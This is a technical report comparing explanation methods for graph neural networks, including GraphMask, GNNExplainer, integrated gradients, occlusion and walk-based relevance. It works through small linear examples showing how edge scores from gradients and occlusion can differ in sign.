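A more serious objection to the smallest explanation is that it can be the same for different networks. Azzolin and colleagues compare a classifier that checks whether a graph has any edge with one that checks whether every node has an edge. On every graph where the two agree, their smallest explanations are identical. The same happens with the stars, where a network that only checked for a black edge would get the same one-edge explanation as the network that counts. The explanation would therefore not help someone tell which of the two they had trained.

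Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) generalise this point in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*. Every graph has an explanation that preserves its label when everything else is removed, because the whole graph qualifies, but for some tasks such an explanation carries no information about the classifier. They also study a stricter requirement, that every graph containing the explanation should get the same label. No explanation can meet this requirement for a graph contained in another graph with a different label, such as a "yes" star whose label changes when enough blue edges are added. In MUTAG, a standard dataset of real molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, 14% of the molecules are contained in one with the opposite label.

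The six-edge answer also has a weakness, because Schlichtkrull and colleagues infer it from the task and the network's perfect accuracy, without looking inside the network. In their digit task, De Cao and colleagues gave the network's hidden states only two dimensions, plotted them, and saw that a straight line separated the digits named in the query from all the others. The first part of that network evidently filters out irrelevant digits, and the rest must do the counting. This is better evidence that the network uses every 8 and every 1.

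Very short explanations can also have a cause unrelated to hindsight. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word from questions to a reading-comprehension model. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. They attribute this to the model's overconfidence on meaningless inputs. A star with one black edge, by contrast, is a meaningful input, and the network answers correctly.

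### How GraphMask works

GraphMask also aims to remove as much as possible, but it uses one small function to choose whether to remove each edge, rather than running a search over each graph. The function uses only the information available to the network at that point.

1. Every edge (u, v) has a separate gate $z_{uv}^{(k)}$ in each layer k, so the explanation is layerwise. An open gate lets the message through. A closed one replaces it with a vector $b^{(k)}$, which GraphMask learns once per layer:

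$$\tilde m_{uv}^{(k)} = z_{uv}^{(k)}\, m_{uv}^{(k)} + \big(1 - z_{uv}^{(k)}\big)\, b^{(k)}$$

2. A small neural network computes the gate from the states of the two nodes and the message between them. It has no access to later layers or to the final prediction.

3. Training minimises the number of gates that are not exactly zero, known as the L0 penalty, as long as the masked output stays close to the original one. For each graph the objective is

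$$\#\{\text{open gates}\} + \lambda\,(D - \beta)$$

where D measures the divergence between the two outputs and β is the tolerance, 0.03 in all the experiments. The multiplier λ grows while D exceeds the tolerance and shrinks once D is below it.

4. The trained function then explains graphs that it did not see in training.

The replacement vector is there because some edges matter only for normalisation, and a network can become unstable when nodes lose most of their neighbours. Replacing a message, unlike deleting the edge, leaves the number of neighbours unchanged. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) also applies this distinction to integrated gradients and GNNExplainer.

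The L0 penalty is stricter than GNNExplainer's size penalty, in which a gate of 0.1 adds only a tenth as much as a fully open gate. GraphMask counts a gate of 0.1 in full because it still lets information through. The number of open gates jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful derivative. GraphMask therefore draws each gate at random during training, from a distribution in which exactly 0 and exactly 1 both have positive probability. The expected number of open gates changes smoothly, so gradient descent can reduce it. All the gates start out mostly open.

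Of these ingredients, sharing one function across examples is the one that removes the hindsight bias. With the same random gates and penalty but separate optimisation for each star, recall drops from 100% to 26.2% (fifth row of the results table).

All the nodes in a star begin with the same features, so all its black edges carry identical messages. The function has to give these edges identical gates, so it must keep or drop them together. It could keep the black edges and drop the blue ones, but then the masked network would output "yes" for any star with a black edge, which is wrong for much of the training set. Keeping both colours is practically the only option left. The task therefore partly determines the score of 99.4%, which is weaker evidence about graphs in which similar edges play different roles.

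### The case against gradients

Schlichtkrull and colleagues prefer masks to gradients mainly because a low gradient score doesn't guarantee that the network ignores an edge. In both small examples above, edges with a gradient of zero mattered. A closed gate in GraphMask does come with a guarantee, because one can run the masked network and compare the outputs.

They also object that two networks that compute the same function can receive different explanations. They demonstrate this with layerwise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through the network by special rules. The demonstration doesn't apply to plain gradients or integrated gradients, because a derivative depends on the function and not on how a network implements it.

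A third objection is that integrated gradients undervalue long paths in deep networks. While the gates are partly open, information from far away passes through several of them and arrives weakened. Suppose a signal of strength 1 passes through three gates in a row. With every gate at α, the output is α³ and each gate scores ⅓, although closing any one of them would block the whole signal. If the signal passed through only one gate, that gate would score 1. The opposite happens with redundant evidence, where integrated gradients give more credit than occlusion does.

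However, in their own table integrated gradients has an F1 of 90.8%, far ahead of GNNExplainer and of GraphMask without shared training. This figure may understate the method. To turn scores into a yes or no for each edge, Schlichtkrull and colleagues took absolute values and applied one threshold to all the stars, though they note that the scores varied greatly with the number of edges. Completeness would lead one to expect this variation, since more edges have to share a similar total. A threshold set separately for each star might have done better. The table includes neither plain gradients nor occlusion of single edges, so it can't settle the wider comparison between the two families on this task. It is, however, evidence against optimising a mask separately for each example.

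More recent evidence supports this. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 graph networks by hand so that each detects one pattern of atoms in molecules. The correct explanation is therefore known and, as with the stars, includes every copy of the pattern. Integrated gradients performed best, while GNNExplainer mostly did no better than chance.

The final step of these networks had a large influence. In one version the output is the maximum over all the nodes, so the gradient reaches only the node with the highest value and misses other copies of the pattern. Integrated gradients ranked all the right atoms above all the others for only one of the 14 patterns. The second version computes

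$$1 - \prod_v (1 - p_v)$$

where $p_v$ is 1 if the pattern is present at node v and 0 if it isn't. There they succeeded on 11 patterns. Plain gradients have no chance when this second version finds two copies, because the slope for each copy contains the factor 1 − 1 = 0 from the other, just as in min(1, a + b). Matuszek and colleagues built these networks to expose such failures and do not claim that trained ones fail as often.

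### Three layers of a question-answering network

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also applied GraphMask to a 2019 question-answering network that takes a query and a set of documents and picks the entity that answers the query. The nodes are mentions of entities. Three types of edge link mentions with the same wording, mentions in the same document and mentions that refer to the same thing, and a fourth links all remaining pairs. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell from 59.0% to 58.6%.

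Just over half of the retained edges were in the first of the three message-passing layers. The other two methods put most of their scores in the last layer.

| | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained edges, GraphMask | 51.6% | 28.8% | 19.6% |
| Total score, integrated gradients | 11.3% | 33.0% | 55.7% |
| Total score, GNNExplainer | 4.3% | 11.9% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy without the layer's edges | 33.1% | 41.6% | 52.0% |

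The bottom row supports GraphMask, since dropping the first layer's edges hurt performance the most. GNNExplainer mostly kept last-layer edges that point to the predicted answer, which is hindsight bias again. GraphMask without shared training did the same, with 91.0% of its retained edges in the last layer.

But the accuracy figures don't reliably measure how much each layer contributes. In another experiment, Schlichtkrull and colleagues randomly discarded increasing shares of the edges that GraphMask had kept. With no edges left in any layer, accuracy was still 45.2%, well above the 33.1% that remained after dropping the first layer alone. Loss of information can't explain this difference, because dropping one layer removes less than dropping them all. The later layers may have performed poorly because they received states unlike any in training. GraphMask's training schedule could also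 bias how the kept edges are divided between layers, because it introduces gates from the last layer downwards and so starts pruning that layer while the earlier ones are intact. The choice of edges also varies somewhat between training runs, with agreement across five random seeds of 0.65 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The network's developers had found that edges between mentions of the same thing brought little benefit overall. GraphMask kept some of these edges, all in the first layer. Only 2.3% of those it kept joined mentions that were also linked by an edge for identical wording, compared with 32.4% in the full dataset. The network seems to use these edges where there is no identical wording to link the mentions, so an average over all questions understates their usefulness.

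The second application was a network that labels the roles of words in a sentence, such as who did what to whom. GraphMask kept only 4% of the network's messages, and F1 fell by about half a point. The network already multiplies each message by a learned gate, but the size of these gates was a poor explanation of which messages it needed. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped the messages with unusually low gates, 42% of the total, performance fell by 16.1%, so many of those messages were evidently still in use.

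## A two-layer linear network worked by hand: one edge, several walks

Nonlinear units are not needed to make occlusion and gradients disagree. A second layer is enough, even in a network that only adds. Take three nodes in a row,

v – u – w,

and a two-layer network in which every node replaces its state with the sum of its neighbours' states. All weights are 1, there is no activation function, and no node sends a message to itself. The prediction concerns v. Node v has the feature −2, w has the feature 3, and the feature of u can be any number.

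### Opposite signs on the same edge

Put a gate ω on the edge v–u and a gate ω′ on u–w, each shared by both arcs and both layers. After the first layer, u holds $\omega x_v + \omega' x_w$. In the second layer v receives this sum through the gate ω again, so the output is

$$\Phi = \omega(\omega x_v + \omega' x_w) = \omega^2 x_v + \omega\omega' x_w$$

With both gates at 1, this is −2 + 3 = 1. The feature of u does not contribute because no two-step walk from u ends at v.

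Removing the edge v–u leaves v without neighbours, and the output falls from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives the edge a score of 1. The derivative with respect to the edge's weight ω is $2\omega x_v + \omega' x_w = -4 + 3 = -1$, which has the opposite sign. For the edge u–w, occlusion and the gradient agree.

| Edge | Occlusion | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| v–u | 1 | −1 |
| u–w | 3 | 3 |

The edge v–u can have scores of opposite sign because the output does not rise steadily with ω. With ω′ held at 1, the output is 3ω − 2ω², which rises from 0 at ω = 0 to a peak of 1.125 at ω = ¾, then falls to 1 at ω = 1. Weakening the edge by a tenth raises the output to 1.08, halving it leaves the output at 1, and removing it lowers the output to 0. Both scores describe this curve correctly, but the negative gradient does not mean that removing the edge would raise the output.

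Ancona and colleagues proved that occlusion, Gradient × Input and integrated gradients coincide on linear models. This network is linear in the node features, so all three methods give the same feature scores: −2 to v, 3 to w and 0 to u. It is not linear in the edges, so the proof does not cover edge scores. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) traces this nonlinearity to the fact that a graph network uses its graph at every layer, not just the first, so edges get multiplied by one another. The paper also warns that feature scores may reflect only a node's role in the first layer. Here u scores 0 although everything that reaches v passes through it.

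### Writing the output as a sum over walks

The same multiplication works for any linear sum network. Let layer ℓ compute

$$h_v^{(\ell)} = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \omega_{uv} W^{(\ell)} h_u^{(\ell-1)}$$

where $W^{(\ell)}$ is the layer's weight matrix. Start from the output, replace each state by the sum that produced it, and continue down to the input features. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every way of choosing a neighbour in each layer, which is to say for every walk $\pi = j_0 \to j_1 \to \dots \to j_L$ that ends at the target:

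$$\Phi = \sum_{\pi} c_\pi \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \omega_{j_{\ell-1} j_\ell}, \qquad c_\pi = W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)} x_{j_0}$$

We call $c_\pi$ the value of the walk $\pi$. The example has two walks, v→u→v with value −2 and w→u→v with value 3. Since all nodes share the same weight matrices, a walk's value depends only on where it starts. The output is therefore the sum of the nodes' features after multiplication by all the matrices, with each node counted once for every L-step walk from it to the target.

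He and colleagues use this expansion in their proofs about layerwise explanations. Schnake and colleagues use Taylor expansion to derive a coarser version, in which each term belongs to a "bag" of L edges. The bag records how often each edge occurs but not the order. The term for the bag that holds v–u twice is half the second derivative of Φ with respect to ω, which is −2. The term for the bag with one copy of each edge is the mixed derivative, 3. Splitting the bags into walks restores the order, and some explanation methods score whole walks this way.

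Removing several edges at once leaves only the walks in the expansion that stay inside the remaining subgraph. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, define the relevance of a subgraph as the sum over the walks inside it. The number of these walks grows exponentially with depth, but the distributive law makes it possible to add up their contributions layer by layer, with work that grows only linearly with depth. For the linear network here, computing this sum amounts to running the network on the subgraph.

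### An edge used k times counts k times

Now single out one undirected edge e, leave all other gates at 1, and let $k_\pi$ be the number of times that walk π uses e in either direction. The output is a polynomial in that edge's gate:

$$\Phi(\omega_e) = \sum_\pi c_\pi\, \omega_e^{k_\pi}$$

Setting the gate to 0 removes every walk that uses e, once each, however often it does so. Differentiating at 1 instead brings down the exponent:

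$$\mathrm{Occ}(e) = \sum_{\pi:\,k_\pi \ge 1} c_\pi, \qquad \mathrm{Grad}(e) = \sum_{\pi} k_\pi c_\pi$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathrm{Grad}(e) - \mathrm{Occ}(e) = \sum_{\pi:\,k_\pi \ge 1} (k_\pi - 1)\, c_\pi$$

Only walks that use the edge more than once make the gradient differ from the occlusion score. In the example, v→u→v uses v–u twice and has the value −2, so the gradient is lower than the occlusion score by 2. This formula and the v – u – w example are new in this report, but both rest on the decomposition into walks in the paper by He and colleagues.

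In a two-layer network, the only walks that use an edge twice and end at the target are round trips from the target to a neighbour and back. The value of each round trip comes from the target's own features, so gradient minus occlusion is the same number for every edge that touches the target, and zero for every other edge. The two methods therefore rank the target's own edges identically, but they can give those edges different signs and rank them differently against edges further out.

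The same multiple counting arose earlier in network science. In *Communicability Betweenness in Complex Networks*, Estrada, Higham and Hatano (2009) score a node r by the share of walks between other nodes that pass through it, weighting a walk of length k by 1/k!. Removing r's edges loses each walk through r once, whereas the derivative in the direction of that removal counts a walk with d visits to r 2d times, because each visit uses one edge in and one edge out. If no walk visited r more than once, the derivative would be exactly twice the effect of removal in size. On their test network of 8 nodes and 19 edges, the ratio ranged from 2.08 to 2.96.

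Estrada and colleagues regard this excess as minor, which is reasonable for their measure but not for message passing. Their walks all count positively, so the derivative and the effect of removal can never point in opposite directions. The factor 1/k! also makes the long walks, the ones with repeated visits, nearly irrelevant. In a message-passing network, the values can be negative, and all walks have the same length, so a walk that goes back and forth is not down-weighted relative to the others.

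Adding layers to the v – u – w network shows how much the repetition can matter. Each extra pair of layers lets information at u go out to a neighbour and return, which multiplies the output by $\omega^2 + \omega'^2$. (With an odd number of layers, only the feature of u reaches v.)

| Layers | Output | Occlusion of v–u | Gradient of v–u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
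| 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Removing v–u always makes the output zero, so its occlusion score equals the output. The edge's gradient starts out negative, is zero at four layers and is twice the occlusion score at eight. At six layers, some walks use the edge six times, and the two scores match only because the gradient's extra counts for positive and negative walks happen to cancel.

### Separate gates for separate layers

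The multiple counting disappears once each layer has its own gates. The output of the two-layer example becomes

$$\Phi = \omega_{uv}^{(2)}\big(\omega_{vu}^{(1)} x_v + \omega_{wu}^{(1)} x_w\big)$$

Closing the gate on v→u in layer 1 raises the output from 1 to 3, for a score of −2. Closing the gate on u→v in layer 2 lowers the output from 1 to 0, for a score of 1. Closing the gate on w→u in layer 1 lowers it from 1 to −2, for a score of 3. The gradients with respect to these gates equal the scores.

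The two uses of v–u therefore score −2 and 1, and their sum, −1, is the edge's input-level gradient. This sum counts the walk v→u→v, whose value is −2, twice, because both layerwise scores include it. Input-level occlusion counts the walk once and gives +1.

Proposition 4.4 of He and colleagues covers the general case. For a linear network and any layer ℓ, the gradient of the arc i→j in that layer is

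$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \omega_{ij}^{(\ell)}} = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial h_j^{(\ell)}}\; W^{(\ell)}\; h_i^{(\ell-1)}$$

and the gradients of all the arcs in layer ℓ add up to Φ. The proof only requires sorting the walks.

1. Every walk uses exactly one arc in layer ℓ. Grouping the walks by that arc gives $\Phi = \sum_{(i,j)} \omega_{ij}^{(\ell)} S_{ij}$, where $S_{ij}$ adds up the walks through i→j in layer ℓ, each with its value and its gates from the other layers.
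2. No gate from layer ℓ appears in $S_{ij}$. So Φ is a straight line in $\omega_{ij}^{(\ell)}$, with slope $S_{ij}$. With all gates at 1, the slopes add up to Φ, which is the second claim.
3. A walk through this arc consists of a route that reaches i after ℓ − 1 layers, the arc itself, and a route from j to the target. Any first part can go with any last part, so the sum over walks factorises. The first parts add up to the state $h_i^{(\ell-1)}$, the last parts to the derivative of Φ with respect to $h_j^{(\ell)}$, and the arc contributes $W^{(\ell)}$. This is the first claim.

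In a linear network, layerwise occlusion equals the layerwise gradient (Corollary 4.5), which follows from the straight line in step 2. This saves a lot of computation because one backward pass gives every layerwise occlusion score.

He and colleagues note that the scores also predict the effect of removing any number of arcs from one layer, since Φ is jointly linear in that layer's gates. The prediction can fail for arcs from different layers. Closing v→u in layer 1 and u→v in layer 2 lowers the output by 1, although their scores add up to −1, which predicts a rise of 1. The scores of all L layers add up to L times the output, so anyone who adds them to get a total for the whole network should divide by L.

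With ReLU units, the gradients no longer always equal the occlusion scores. If the network has no biases, the gradients for each layer's gates still add up to the output, because multiplying all of those gates by the same positive number does not switch any unit on or off.

Neurons can pose the same problem as edges, because a graph network applies the same neurons at every node. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) look for the connections between neurons that a graph network needs for an algorithm such as finding shortest paths. Each connection gets one score per node, and they take the mean. Their basic score is a first-order approximation of the effect of removal, so it is related to Gradient × Input. As with the two uses of v–u, averaging the scores for separate copies does not generally give the effect of removing all the copies at once.

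### Arcs or undirected edges

A third option, between one gate per edge and one gate per edge and layer, is to give each direction of an edge its own gate, shared by all layers. In their input-level explanations, He and colleagues do this by treating an undirected graph as a directed one with two arcs per edge. In the two-layer example, both methods then give v→u a score of −2, u→v a score of 1, w→u a score of 3 and u→w a score of 0.

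This agreement holds for every two-layer linear network without self-loops. To use the same arc in both layers, a walk would have to be back at the arc's start immediately after reaching its end. With three layers there is time to return, as in i→j→i→j. Extend the path to v – u – w – y, give u the feature −2 and y the feature 5, and keep v as the target. Three walks end there:

- u→v→u→v, with the value −2
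- u→w→u→v, with the value −2
- y→w→u→v, with the value 5

The output is 1. All three walks end with the arc u→v, so its occlusion score is also 1. The first walk uses the arc twice, so its gradient is −4 − 2 + 5 = −1. The two scores can therefore have opposite signs for a single arc too, but only with one more layer. They differ more for the undirected edge v–u. The first walk uses this edge three times, so its gradient is −3, while its occlusion score is still 1.

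In a directed graph without cycles or self-loops, a walk can never reuse an arc, so occlusion and gradients agree on every arc for a linear network of any depth. Citation graphs are close to this case because papers mostly cite earlier papers, but only if messages travel in one direction. If messages can travel both ways along an edge, a walk can reuse that edge even when the graph has no cycles. On the path v – u – w, for example, the walk v→u→v uses the edge between v and u twice.

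For a chemical bond, one gate per edge is the natural choice, because a bond cannot be removed in only one direction. Occlusion then has to remove both arcs in the same run. For v–u, this gives a score of +1, whereas removing each arc separately and adding the two scores gives −1, the edge's gradient.

The choice also affects a learned mask. Suppose the positive output is the predicted class, there are no penalties, and all gates start near one half. With a gate on each arc, gradient descent closes v→u and opens u→v and w→u, which raises the output from 1 to 3. With a gate on each edge, the mask cannot suppress v→u→v without weakening w→u→v. It settles at ω = ¾ and ω′ = 1, the peak of the curve described earlier, with an output of 1.125.

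The Positive Gradients baseline, which matched GNNExplainer almost perfectly on the one-layer task, fails here if the gates are on undirected edges. It drops v–u and keeps u–w, which leaves a subgraph on which the output is 0. The sign rule of He and colleagues does not apply, because the gradient of v–u changes sign at ω = ¾. They acknowledge that even a linear model can depend nonlinearly on input-level edge weights.

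### Integrated gradients divide by the number of layers

Integrated gradients open all the gates together. With every gate at α, a walk with L gated edges has its value multiplied by $\alpha^L$, so the derivative with respect to any one gate is $\alpha^{L-1}$ times the derivative at the intact graph. The average of $\alpha^{L-1}$ between 0 and 1 is 1/L, and therefore

$$\mathrm{IG}(e) = \frac{\mathrm{Grad}(e)}{L}$$

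In the two-layer example, this gives −0.5 for v–u and 1.5 for u–w. The scores add up to the output of 1, as completeness requires, but the score for v–u still has the opposite sign to its occlusion score. Under these conditions, a single gradient and a division give the same result as averaging 20 to 300 gradients.

A more general result in *Importance Sampling for Nonlinear Models* (2025) covers the case where a further function acts on such an output. Suppose one explains the probability σ(Φ) instead of the score Φ. The integrated gradients are then

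$$\frac{\sigma(\Phi) - \sigma(0)}{L\,\Phi}\,\mathrm{Grad}(e)$$

as long as Φ is not zero. For the example this gives about −0.12 and 0.35. The factor is the same for all edges and is positive here, so the ranking and the signs do not change.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) expands a network's output into products of its inputs and works out what share of each product a method assigns to each input. With gates as the inputs, each walk is one such product, so the same analysis gives how each method divides the credit for a walk. The methods compared include the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding an edge over all possible orders of adding the edges.

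| Method | Credit to an edge that a walk of value c uses k times |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | c |
| Edge gradient | kc |
| Integrated gradients | kc/L |
| Shapley value | c divided by the number of different edges in the walk |

The edge-gradient row comes from the walk formula above. Deng and colleagues describe Gradient × Input as using only a first-order term, but that description does not fit edge gradients at the intact graph. The example has no first-order terms when expanded around the graph without edges, yet its gradients at the intact graph are −1 and 3.

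On the two-layer path, the Shapley values are also −0.5 and 1.5. They start to differ from integrated gradients on longer walks. Of the four steps in w→u→v→u→v, three use v–u and one uses u–w. Integrated gradients therefore assign three quarters of this walk's value to v–u, while the Shapley value assigns half to each edge.

Deng and colleagues argue that a faithful method should allocate each joint effect exactly once. Occlusion fails this test because it gives the full value of w→u→v to both of its edges, and its scores add up to 4 when the output is 1. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value pass. The requirement is sensible for dividing up a total, but meeting it does not make the scores good predictions of the effect of removing an edge. Both methods give v–u a score of −0.5, yet removing that edge lowers the output by 1.

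Self-loops complicate the division by L. The part of PyTorch Geometric's code that appears in the forum thread *AssertionError when calling pytorch geometrics GNNexplainer* gives self-loops a fixed mask weight of 1, so a walk that pauses at a node passes through fewer than L adjustable gates. Suppose that every node in the example also keeps its own state, through a self-loop without a gate, and that u has the feature 1. The output is now

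$$\Phi = x_v + 2\omega x_u + \omega^2 x_v + \omega\omega' x_w$$

which is still 1. The gradient of v–u is 2 − 4 + 3 = 1, and half of that is 0.5, but the integrated gradient is 2 − 2 + 1.5 = 1.5, because the two walks that start at u pass through only one gate each and count in full. The (k − 1) formula needs no such correction. Occlusion gives v–u a score of 3, and the gradient is again lower by 2, the contribution of the round trip v→u→v.

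## The infection task: tracing evidence over four hops

In the infection task, the evidence for a prediction is a chain of arcs, so the task is a natural test of methods that score whole walks. In the first version, Baldassarre and Azizpour's toy disease spreads by only one step, so the evidence is a single arc. Faber and colleagues used longer chains in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), where the network has to predict how many arcs the disease must cross to reach the target from the nearest infected node.

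He and colleagues generated random graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected. They included each possible arc with probability 0.004, so a node had about four incoming arcs on average. The six classes were the distances from 0 to 4 and a distance of 5 or more. They trained a four-layer network with sum aggregation and ReLU units on four graphs, and it classified every node of a fifth graph correctly.

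Each node in such a network also has to carry its own state forward to the next layer. Otherwise only walks of exactly four arcs would reach the target, and the network would often miss an infected node one arc away. A chain of three arcs, s → a → b → t, fits into four layers if the evidence stays at one node for one layer. This can happen at any of the four nodes, so four different walks follow the same path.

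### Why the right explanation is a path

Suppose s is infected and s → a → b → t is the only shortest path to t. Deleting arcs can only make distances longer, so if we keep these three arcs and delete every other arc, the distance is still 3. Deleting any one of the three changes the distance. The path is therefore sufficient for the answer, and every arc in it is necessary, which leaves less room for disagreement about the right explanation than in the star task. A distance of 3 also requires all the nodes closer to t to be healthy, which the path does not show. That evidence is in the node features, so deleting arcs would not reveal it.

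For a program that computed distances exactly, occlusion would single out these three arcs, which could then be joined into a path. This fails if a second path of the same length runs through other nodes, because removing any single arc then changes nothing and every occlusion score is zero, as with the redundant edges in min(1, a + b). It can also fail where routes cross, which *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan et al., 2022) illustrates with a congested road junction. Scores for the roads show which ones carry the traffic, but not which way the cars from each road turn, which a planner needs to know to build an overpass.

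The same can happen in a network. Let a and b both point to m, let m point to c and d, and let both of these point to t. Here are two possible sets of walk scores:

| Walk | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a → m → c → t | 1 | 0 |
| a → m → d → t | 0 | 1 |
| b → m → c → t | 0 | 1 |
| b → m → d → t | 1 | 0 |

Each of the six arcs has a total of 1 in both cases, so even layerwise edge scores can't distinguish them. A linear sum network could not produce either case, because the value of a walk in such a network depends only on where the walk starts. A network with ReLU units can produce both if c and d have different units switched on and so pass on different parts of m's state.

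### Edge scores on the trained network

He and colleagues compared six sets of edge scores on the test graph: Positive Gradients, GNNExplainer, edge gradients, occlusion, random scores and a mask that keeps the whole four-hop neighbourhood. The cosine similarity between GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients averaged 0.8472 (standard deviation 0.0672), well below the almost perfect match on the one-layer task.

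Some of this drop is expected, because in a deeper network an edge's gradient can change sign as its gate closes. The optimisation may also have stopped too early. He and colleagues ran GNNExplainer for 100 rounds at a learning rate of 0.003, compared with 0.5 on the one-layer task. PyTorch Geometric's version uses the Adam optimiser, which typically changes each mask parameter by no more than about the learning rate per round, so gates that start near 0.5 would finish between roughly 0.43 and 0.57. If 60% of the edges had positive gradients, a mask with every gate moved that far in the right direction would have a similarity of about 0.85 with Positive Gradients, and a mask with no gates moved would have 0.77. The reported figure is therefore compatible with almost complete agreement about direction, and is weak evidence about where the masks would have ended up if optimisation had continued.

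Edge gradients and occlusion gave nearly the same scores in each of the four layers, even though the proof that they are equal does not cover ReLU units. To extend the proof to these units, He and colleagues assume that every unit is active independently and with the same probability, which makes the network linear on average. That is a strong assumption, because whether a unit is active depends on its inputs, including the arc being removed, so the experiment supports the equivalence better than this argument does.

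### How to score a walk

Neither kind of layerwise score solves the problem of crossing routes. For that, each walk needs a score of its own. Let the walk visit the nodes $j_0, j_1, \dots, j_L$, where $j_L$ is the target. Its score is

$$R = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial h_{j_L}^{(L)}} \; J^{(L)} \cdots J^{(1)} \; x_{j_0}, \qquad J^{(\ell)} = \frac{\partial h_{j_\ell}^{(\ell)}}{\partial h_{j_{\ell-1}}^{(\ell-1)}}$$

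Each matrix $J^{(\ell)}$, called a Jacobian, holds the derivatives of one node's state with respect to the previous node's state. The calculation runs backwards:

1. Take the derivative of the class score with respect to the target's final state. This is a list with one number per hidden unit.
2. Multiply it by the Jacobian of the walk's last arc. In a ReLU network this is the layer's weight matrix, with zeros for the units that are switched off.
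3. Do the same for each earlier arc, back to the first layer.
4. Multiply the resulting list by the features of the starting node, entry by entry, and add up the products.

Without ReLU units, this is the walk value $c_\pi$ of the linear network. Schnake and colleagues call the method GNN-GI because it is nested Gradient × Input. It scores the last arc with Gradient × Input, treats that score as a new output, and repeats this for the arc before it until it reaches the start of the walk. The scores of all walks that start at a node sum to that node's ordinary Gradient × Input score.

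Schnake and colleagues use GNN-GI only as a baseline, for two reasons. When units have biases, its walk scores no longer add up to the output, so they leave part of the prediction unexplained. In deep networks, gradients also become erratic, an effect known as shattering, which makes the scores noisy.

Their preferred method, GNN-LRP, replaces each step with a rule from layer-wise relevance propagation. Every hidden unit k of a node K has some relevance to hand back, and unit j of a neighbour J receives the share

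$$\frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w_{jk}^{\wedge}}{\sum_{J',\,j'} \lambda_{J'K}\, h_{j'}\, w_{j'k}^{\wedge}}, \qquad w^{\wedge} = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$$

where $\lambda_{JK}$ is the weight of the arc, $h_j$ the activation of unit j and $w_{jk}$ the network's weight between the two units. The number γ is a setting that boosts positive weights. Say a unit with a relevance of 1 receives two inputs, +3 and −2. With γ = 0, their shares are 3 and −2, which is what plain gradients give in a network without biases. With γ = 2, the positive input counts three times, the total becomes 9 − 2 = 7, and the shares are 1.29 and −0.29. They still add up to 1, but the large scores that cancelled each other have shrunk.

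In 2020, Schnake and colleagues tested the methods by removing nodes in the order that, according to each explanation, should change the output least. On a synthetic task with a GCN, the output changed by 1.93 on average for GNN-LRP, 2.20 for GNN-GI, 2.10 for GNNExplainer and 3.39 for a random order. On VGG-16, a deep image network that one can treat as a graph network on a grid, the changes were 6.05 for GNN-LRP, 7.78 for GNN-GI and 11.47 for a random order. The gap between GNN-LRP and GNN-GI was larger on the deeper network, which is consistent with the worry about shattering. GNNExplainer was slightly ahead of GNN-LRP in a companion test on sentences, where the aim was to raise the output quickly by adding nodes.

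GNN-LRP's robustness comes with drawbacks. When γ is above zero, the score is no longer the derivative of any function, and the user has to choose γ for each layer. GNN-LRP is also subject to Schlichtkrull and colleagues' objection that relevance propagation can explain equivalent networks differently.

### How many walks are there?

Schnake and colleagues compute each walk's score with its own forward and backward pass, so the computing time depends on the number of walks. In the graphs of He and colleagues, a node receives about four arcs plus its own state, so every layer multiplies the number of walks by about five. Four layers give 5⁴ = 625 walks per target, which a computer can easily list. Ten layers would give almost ten million.

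In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) count far more walks because their formula includes every sequence of nodes. A graph with 1,000 nodes has 10¹⁵ sequences of five. They estimated that exhaustive GNN-LRP would take more than 10¹¹ seconds, or over 3,000 years, on such a graph. This overstates the problem for a single target in a sparse graph, but the number of walks still grows exponentially with the number of hops.

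### Finding the best walk without listing them all

Their first search looks for walks between hidden units. Each walk specifies one unit at every node it visits, and its score is a product of single numbers, so the best way to continue from a unit to the output does not depend on how the walk reached that unit. The search therefore goes backwards from the output and stores only the best continuation for each unit in each layer. This is the max-product algorithm, which also finds the most probable sequence of states in a Markov chain. Xiong and colleagues had used the related sum-product algorithm in 2022 to add up the walks inside a subgraph.

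Because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, the search ranks walks by absolute score and then discards those with negative scores. To find the second-best walk, it groups the remaining walks by the first layer in which they depart from the best one and searches each group separately. The time needed to find the first walk grows only linearly with depth.

Usually, though, people want walks between nodes, whose scores sum over the hidden units on the walk. A strong walk between nodes may consist of many weak walks between units. The shortcut also fails, because the best way to continue from a node can depend on which of its units the evidence reached.

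Suppose node m has two hidden units with the values 3 and 4. Node a contributed all of the first, while b and b′ contributed 2 each to the second. From m, the first unit reaches the target t only through c and the second only through d, because other neighbours have switched off the remaining units at c and d. The best walk is a → m → c → t, with a score of 3. But a search that stores only one continuation for m has to choose it before the start of the walk is determined. The total is 3 through c and 4 through d, so the search picks d and returns a walk from b or b′ that scores 2.

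Xiong and colleagues accept this error and call their search for node-level walks approximate. The error does little harm when the best continuation would be the same for most of a node's units. They listed all the walks for small samples from four datasets and found that the approximate search was accurate when γ was at least 0.2 but poor at γ = 0.

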